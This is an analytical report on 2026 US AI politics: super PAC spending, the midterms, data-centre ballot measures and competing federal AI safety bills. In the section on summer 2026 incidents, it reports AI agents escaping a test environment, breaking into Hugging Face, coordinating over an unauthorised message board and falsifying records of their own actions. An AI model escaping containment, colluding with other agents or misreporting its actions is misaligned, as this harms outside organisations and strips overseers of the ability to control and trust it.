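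Bores's position improved after the attacks began. The betting market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance in November and 31% on the day before the vote. Polls had him nine points behind in April and no more than four behind in May. Some observers thought the attacks had raised his profile, and the industry's opposition did bring him national coverage. But he also had seven months of campaigning and $19 million of help between November and the vote, so the odds do not show which of these improved his position. Much of the money on his side arrived late, and Transformer could not tell how much it helped him.

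The race was an ambiguous warning to other politicians. Bores lost, and a legislator weighing an AI bill might well remember that. But the winner, Lasher, wanted a national moratorium on data centre construction, and he said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of "the two big AI companies". The race also mobilised AI safety donors and contributed to the revolt at OpenAI that led to Leading the Future losing Brockman's second gift, which was three times what the group had spent against Bores.

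Bores's defeat was a better result for AI safety advocates than Carrick Flynn's two-to-one loss in 2022. Bores had held office locally, and voters heard a great deal about his views on AI. But he lost despite having more outside money than Flynn had, so AI safety was not enough to win even among voters who were probably sympathetic to regulation. Lasher also supported limits on the industry, which may have made it harder for those voters to choose between the candidates on that issue.

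### What a win rate can show

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. This record doesn't prove that the group has great power, because a group can get the same record by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway. If each of the 26 candidates whose primaries were over had a 90% chance of winning without any help, 23 or 24 of them would win on average, and 25 or more would win about a quarter of the time.

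To measure any effect of the network's support, one would have to compare these candidates with similar ones it did not support. They would need to be running for the same kind of seat, with comparable endorsements, funds and poll standing before the advertising began. If the supported candidates then gained more, the money might explain the difference. Even this comparison could mislead, since the network may have had private polls showing who was about to rise. A better test would be to advertise in randomly chosen parts of a district and compare the votes there with those elsewhere, but a donor who wants to win will seldom agree to leave part of the district without advertising.

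Win rates also don't measure the influence that donors hope to have on legislators. A donor could buy a lot of this influence without changing any election result, and could have none even after winning nearly every race. One test would be whether willingness to sponsor AI bills fell more after Bores lost among members who fear a hard primary than among members with secure seats.

### The networks in November

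On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. As of 1 December they held at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30.

The table gives NDTV Profit's count of how the two networks did, published shortly after the election.

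| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Spent on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

These figures are provisional. Super PACs had until early December to report their spending around the election to the Federal Election Commission, and the reports do not cover everything a nonprofit spends on lobbying or issue advertisements. The counts also differ in places. Transformer's figure for Jobs and Democracy PAC in the Bores race is about $2 million lower than NDTV Profit's figure for Public First as a whole.

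Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. Most of its candidates who faced real competition lost, as Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* noted, citing WIRED. Its Republican arm spent more than $500,000 each on Buckhout and on Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost to Democrats. Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against Flint. The largest failure was in South Carolina, where Trump had chosen Darline Graham to fill the seat of her brother Lindsey, who died in July. Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the count, but she lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

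By then both networks had mostly stopped competing. An analysis by The Intercept, published just before the election, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept thought they pulled back once they saw how voters felt about data centres and AI. Leading the Future said it had focused on primaries because money has more effect there, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both explanations are plausible. Leading the Future's late spending on Graham suggests it had not given up on general elections entirely.

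Public First had a mixed night too. Several of the Republicans it supported lost, which was unsurprising in such a bad year for their party but left the group with fewer Republican allies. The winners it supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although his network had spent nearly a quarter of its money on Bores.

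Leading the Future also can't count on everyone it helped to elect. It spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but ended up favouring state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". But a few friendly legislators may be enough to weaken a bill. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate.

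Spending on this scale did not dominate the election. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, mostly on Republicans, and Fairshake spent $166 million. Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped defeat two years earlier, won back a Senate seat in Ohio after attacking his opponent over tax breaks for data centres.

### Data centres on the ballot

The clearest votes against the AI industry were local. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a Ballotpedia and CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Another tracker listed 33 restrictions as passed or ahead late on election night, with about a dozen results still to come, so the total depends on what each count includes.

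Some of the measures banned data centres or paused their construction, some limited energy use or required a public vote before building, and some only advised officials to act. The count also includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. The places that voted were not typical of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people already feel strongly about a project. Still, 40 wins out of 41 is a striking record, and it fits the polls showing large majorities against having a data centre nearby.

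The measures are much weaker evidence of fear of AI itself. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked to explain why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. AI safety groups gained evidence that voters would act against AI companies, though mostly for reasons other than AI safety.

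A few candidates connected the two subjects. William Lawrence won Michigan's 7th district after building his campaign on opposition to data centres and calling for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning that their own work could cause human extinction. These speeches and platforms show what the candidates thought would be popular, but voters may have backed them for other reasons.

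### What the exit poll asked

In an exit poll reported by NBC News, 23% of voters said AI was "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. Advocates and journalists have cited the combined 56% as evidence that AI helped decide the election.

The meaning of the 56% figure depends on the wording of the question, which news reports paraphrase in three ways. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say voters were rating data centres. Crowell & Moring and The Free Press Journal both say AI and data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a similar result for "AI data centers". A voter angry about her electricity bill could answer yes to any of these, but one who worried about superintelligence and had no data centre nearby might answer no to a question about data centres alone. The figure therefore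 can't be used to measure concern about AI in general, let alone about catastrophe.

NBC's numbers appear to come from a large survey that SSRS ran for the Associated Press, NBC, CBS and several other news organisations, with a margin of error of only 0.6 points. But voters could call as many issues crucial as they liked. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), which carries the Associated Press's analysis, reports that more than half called government corruption crucial and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living, compared with 23% for data centres and AI.

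That is still a large share for a subject that hardly anyone had named in answer to Gallup's open question in September. But the exit poll mentioned the subject and Gallup did not, so it is unclear how much of the difference reflects a rise in salience that autumn. A "major factor" also need not change a vote, since someone who had decided months earlier to vote against Trump's party could truthfully cite data centres as one of her reasons. The answer also doesn't show whether a voter supported or opposed data centres, and some of the 56% presumably wanted more of them.

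### How much of the result AI can explain

Several accounts described AI as a major factor in the Democratic victory. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis that found the lawmakers who pushed hardest for data centres were the most likely to lose. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) looks at a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district. One investment analyst told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

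The survey in The Conversation is more systematic. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But the causation may run the other way, because Trump strongly supported data centres and people who had turned against him may then have turned against data centres too. Republicans' losses alone could likewise explain much of the pattern Newsweek found, because they were closer to the industry in 2026 and lost nearly everywhere.

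Voters had many other reasons to reject Republicans. In the AP's poll, about two-thirds said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and roughly eight in ten of those voted for Democratic House candidates. CBS News (2026) concluded that the election was clearly a referendum on Trump. Carson used Graham's defeat as proof that "being pro-data center can't help you". A simpler explanation is that about six in ten South Carolina voters thought Graham lacked the experience to be a senator.

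Some evidence suggests that data centres did not have a large effect on the vote. Most Republican voters in the exit poll said they didn't want a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced a halt to new data centre permits before the election and still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called it a pause "in name only". His change of position may have come too late to convince anyone, or he may have lost for other reasons. A Marquette poll taken before the election found strong opposition to data centres in Wisconsin, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

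AI could still have decided close House races. If one in 20 of the voters who called the subject crucial had switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of it, that would be a little over 1% of all voters. The margin would have changed by about 2.3 points, since each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. That is only a small part of the swing of more than 18 points in South Carolina. The one in 20 is a guess, and no published poll has measured the true number.

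A better estimate would come from comparing how much support Republicans lost in districts that were similar in 2024, some with a disputed data centre project and some without. It would also help to compare Republicans who defended the industry with colleagues in similar seats who had opposed it from the start. Members of Congress will not wait for such studies. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expected them to be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of the industry's spending. The election gave them some reason to be, although AI's true effect on the results is uncertain.

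## Congress and the White House after the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, four months before the election, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in a setting it believed was sealed off. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, without any human telling them to. Safety advocates had until then described such behavior mostly in hypothetical terms. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for roughly a week, according to a letter from House members described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

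The research groups Redwood Research and METR published a review in late August. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that the review found about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents also falsified records of their own actions on a small scale. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems during security tests, and Meta also reported an incident.

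In 2024 Ted Lieu, co-chair of the House task force on AI, wanted to know exactly what harm a law was meant to stop. Advocates could now cite a case in which a leading company lost control of its systems and was slow to notice. The incidents were break-ins, not catastrophes, and they do not prove that a future system would try to kill anyone. They better support the more modest claim that developers cannot always contain what they are testing. Congress had to rely largely on the companies to learn about the incidents, through what the House members called "self-selected public reporting".

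### Warnings from inside the companies

That July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They were worried about AI systems that help build the next generation of AI, and wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the speed of that work. They did not ask for an immediate stop. The office of Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, presented his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have the federal standards institute, NIST, track how far AI can improve itself.

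The warnings became much blunter in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out the same week. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI to leave more time for safety measures and independent testing. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Shares in AI companies fell around the world when markets opened on Monday, 14 September.

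In 2023, Amodei and Altman had signed the one-sentence statement about extinction but not the letter asking for a pause, which Musk signed. They had now gone further, but they still had not said how much binding oversight they would accept, and legislators had to work out what to ask for.

### The FRONTIER Act

Some of the bills that drew attention that September predated the break-in. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had released their 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It included a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI models. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

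A single bill that long might have gone to eight House committees, so the two authors split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills, on subjects such as research, cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer's duties would grow with its size:

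- **Every frontier developer**, meaning one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, would also publish and follow a safety plan and undergo an independent audit every year.
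- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also hire a licensed private body to check continuously whether their precautions were good enough.

The bill counts precautions as good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That will be hard to judge, because two honest assessors could easily disagree about a model that might speed up medical research for millions of people but also carry a small, unmeasurable chance of helping someone start an epidemic. The developer would choose and pay the assessor, giving the assessor a reason to be lenient. The sponsors tried to limit this problem by having a new Commerce Department official license the private assessors and by asking Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the industry.

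If one of these bodies concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding of danger. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. A developer that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. The ordinary penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation in total.

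The FRONTIER Act resembles the model bill that the Center for AI Policy promoted in Congress before running out of money in 2025. Both rely on private auditors under federal supervision and give the government emergency powers. But the Center wanted an office that could block any model whose audit it found unsatisfactory. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model over its assessor's objections unless the danger was imminent.

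### A ceiling or a floor for the states

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Its targets were SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and laws protecting children would have survived. The ban was far narrower than the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025 and narrower than the three-year freeze in the June draft, but unlike that freeze, it had no end date.

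ARI objected that states would lose their powers immediately, while the federal system of private assessors would take years to set up. It also feared that courts might apply loosely drafted language to laws protecting patients and consumers. The first objection is strong, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days just to write the licensing rules, and the assessors would then have to get licences and hire staff. Congress could solve this problem fairly easily by delaying the preemption until the assessors were at work.

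Trahan went further after the election. On 19 November she released an outline of a new version with what she called "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States could keep or pass laws that protect people more than the federal one. If federal law required an audit every year and California required one every six months, a company in California would need two a year. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build better AI, the subject of the employees' July statement.

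A federal floor removes much of the bill's value to companies, because states could still add their own rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office had promised a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group CCIA, told a Washington panel that day that preemption was worth having only if it produced one consistent national approach. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that the group assumes would follow, so the figure is of little use for estimating the cost of laws on frontier models.

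Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah on the same panel, wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and Washington to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The July bill came fairly close to this division. But Fiefia had also proposed a Utah law on safety plans and incident reports, and he thought it dangerous to restrict the states for even three years.

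### The Senate's proposals

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had published the framework for licensing AI in 2023, wanted the Senate to vote on a bill they had introduced in September 2025. It would create an Energy Department programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems, and developers who refused to take part could not release such systems. They had kept their earlier idea of a government check before release but given the job to an existing department instead of a new independent body. In a September letter to Senate leaders, they argued that the rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that industry-led tests were "not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

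Two Senate Republicans, majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium, were negotiating a separate proposal with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators hoped to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. States would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. In Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), an aide and a lobbyist said the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors.

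The proposal was remarkable coming from Cruz and Thune, because Republicans had rejected a power to block releases after Altman suggested it to the Senate in 2023. The negotiators described their aims differently. Cruz wrote of catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar spoke of the greatest risks posed by AI models in general. Read literally, Cruz's description would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved neither kind of threat.

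On 10 September, a bipartisan AI safety bill seemed possible "as early as next week", according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators disagreed over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress in January.

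Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, took the opposite approach. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in both chambers in September, would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Existing models arguably meet the first two, so the ban might apply much sooner than its name suggests, depending on how many of the criteria a system has to meet.

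| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would enforce it | Effect on state laws | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Publish safety plans, report incidents, accept audits and outside assessment | Commerce Department, the Attorney General and state attorneys general | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | In House committee |
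| Trahan's revision, November | The same, plus duties on self-improving AI | Probably the same | Overrides only weaker laws | Outline only |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Take part in federal testing before release | Energy Department | No override announced | Introduced in 2025, no vote |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune talks | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, admit government auditors | Commerce Department and federal courts | Overrides laws on certain catastrophic risks | No agreed text by 29 September |
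| Sanders-Casar bill | Release no superintelligence, pause advanced development | A new federal agency | No override announced | Introduced in September |

In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which follows the official record, listed no action on the bill after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill's support grew from six sponsors to 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but Trahan was still rewriting the bill when December came. Any of these bills not enacted by early January will lapse with the old Congress.

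Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, thought legislators could move quickly on disclosure and outside audits because both the large developers and the safety advocates supported them. He was right about that support, but "audit" means different things in different proposals. The auditor might be a private firm paid by the developer, a Commerce Department official or an Energy Department laboratory. A bad result might lead to a published report or block the model's release. Legislators who agree that somebody should check frontier models have not yet agreed on these terms, which would cost companies the most.

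### The coalition's three demands

On 16 September, while the Senate talks were still alive, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate. The letter, published by ARI (2026), asked for three things:

- The government, and not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluation of advanced models should be mandatory, both before release and while companies use them internally.
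- Federal law should set a strong minimum and let states go beyond it.

The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute. Alex Bores, who had lost his primary in June, signed as an individual. Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed the letter to the Senate, which included the statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". After the incidents, consumer and family groups were willing to make this claim, which was central to the AI safety community. Fourteen months earlier, the alliance against the moratorium had talked mainly about children, musicians and states' rights.

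The third demand ruled out both the FRONTIER Act as introduced and the Senate negotiators' plan. The consumer group Public Knowledge signed even though, according to a release from Trahan's office carried by Capitol Releases, it also backed the FRONTIER Act. Some members of a coalition may be willing to settle for less than the coalition publicly demands.

### Trump's objections and the voluntary accord

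President Trump rejected the case for new rules on 14 September, two days after Amodei's appeal. He said the government already had enough power to regulate and prosecute AI companies, and that restrictions could help China. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

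Existing laws cover some of the harm, since breaking into a company's computers is a crime and the victim can sue. But those laws mostly apply after the damage, and they are hard to apply when no human intended the break-in. They also do not require a company to let anyone inspect a model before it is used. The argument about China is harder to dismiss, since an American law would not bind Chinese developers. That was why the employees had asked in July for an international effort.

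Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. In 2025 his vice president had suspected that large companies ask for safety rules because the rules benefit them. Neither suspicion helps a legislator judge whether the danger is real, and they cannot both be right about the same rule, though a company might gain from one rule and lose from another.

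On 29 September, the day Semafor reported that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord relied largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety. The Associated Press reported that it allowed for later regulation, while Trump encouraged the industry to police itself.

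The accord addressed only the second of the coalition's demands, and only in part, because it provided for auditors but did not require companies to use them. The letter had already objected that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Biden had also obtained voluntary promises in 2023, but three months later he issued an order requiring companies to report their test results. The 2026 accord at least committed a sceptical president to the principle that outsiders should examine AI companies' safety. It may also have given Republicans a reason to put off legislation, though the Senate talks had already stopped.

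### The House goes home

House leaders were no keener than the president to legislate on AI. On 15 September, seven Democratic and three Republican members urged Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to advance AI legislation at once, writing that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". Johnson had already told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, and that any rules should be made in partnership with the companies. He had a point about expertise, but some of the people he wanted to rely on had just asked for outside supervision.

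The letter became public on 16 September. Johnson cancelled the next day's votes, and the House left for a recess that ran until after the election.

On the same Wednesday the House did pass a bill connected with AI, by 417 votes to 3. The Ratepayer Protection Act tells state regulators to consider making large data centres pay the full cost of the electricity-grid improvements they need. Senate Democrats then blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, when it needed 60, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). On 9 November, after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a different bill that includes protections for electricity customers. Members of both parties had heard from voters about their electricity bills, and leaders found time for the subject. Nearly the whole House backed the first bill and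 the Senate still blocked it, so AI safety bills with many supporters could fail too.

### Plans for the next Congress

On 19 November a group of House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Like other caucuses, it is an informal group of legislators that cannot amend a bill or send it to the floor. It plans to endorse bipartisan bills, connect offices with outside experts, and call in developers and officials to brief members when an AI system causes an incident. It would also give members outside the relevant committees a way to take part. Whitesides chairs it with the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran.

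The caucus has a broad membership. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) lists 26 other founding members. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among them and thought that was notable given the White House's position. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who had urged California's governor to veto SB 1047, both joined. The members also include Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Obernolte, who wants one national standard that companies can accept. Casar and Obernolte agree that the risk deserves attention, but it is hard to imagine a strong bill that both would endorse.

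Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, also disagree among themselves. Khanna plans a bill that would forbid models capable of improving themselves until safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for some employees who break the rules. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, written with Moran, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants NIST to lead model testing. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and now a representative-elect, supports independently verified safety standards, with fines for violations.

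These bills give the work to departments overseen by different committees. Lieu had privately suggested that a Democratic House create a single bipartisan select committee on AI. Jeffries, who expects to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule it out. In November some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it because it might take over subjects their committees handle. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee with the House, but on 1 December he failed to replace Chuck Schumer as Democratic leader. Schumer had not taken a position on the idea.

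If a select committee could write bills rather than only hold hearings, it might spare its members the problem Obernolte and Trahan faced in June, when one draft touched the jurisdictions of up to eight committees. A select committee would also give lobbyists on both sides one small group to concentrate on.

Two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give committee chairs only to members who support binding rules, oppose overriding stronger state laws, and refuse money from the technology industry's super PACs. Their letter, described in Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, named Leading the Future. ARI and Encode helped organise the letter. ARI's co-founder Brad Carson also helped start the Public First network, which Anthropic helps fund, so critics could fairly ask whether the condition on super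 PAC money applies to candidates whom that network supported.

Chairs can decide which bills get a hearing, but Democrats still need Republican votes to pass a binding law. Even if all 56 Democratic senators backed a bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, and the new caucus began with only eight Republicans. Unless Trump changes his mind, any binding law will therefore have to be one he would sign now. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity prices and copyright. He doubted that they could do this and still convince their constituents that the law addressed all their concerns.

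### Chip controls in the defence bill

The AI measure most likely to pass in December had little to do with rogue agents. In November, [company]'s chief executive, [name], admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at a Singapore company already accused of helping restricted AI chips reach China. [Name] resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after [official] lobbied its members.

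The scandal drew attention to the government's own licensing decisions. Records released by the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had been shipped by then. Members of both parties then tried to attach export controls to the annual defence bill, drawing on at least four existing bills. A revised version of one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions of some kind.

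Johnson could support these controls while opposing quick action on AI safety because fear of China, the main argument against safety rules, is an argument for the controls. Some AI safety groups want them too. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund has long lobbied for ways to verify where exported chips end up, and any international agreement to slow AI down would probably also depend on knowing where the chips are. But the controls would not require an American company to test a model or report an escape. On 1 December supporters were still circulating text, and the negotiators on the defence bill could drop it without a separate vote.
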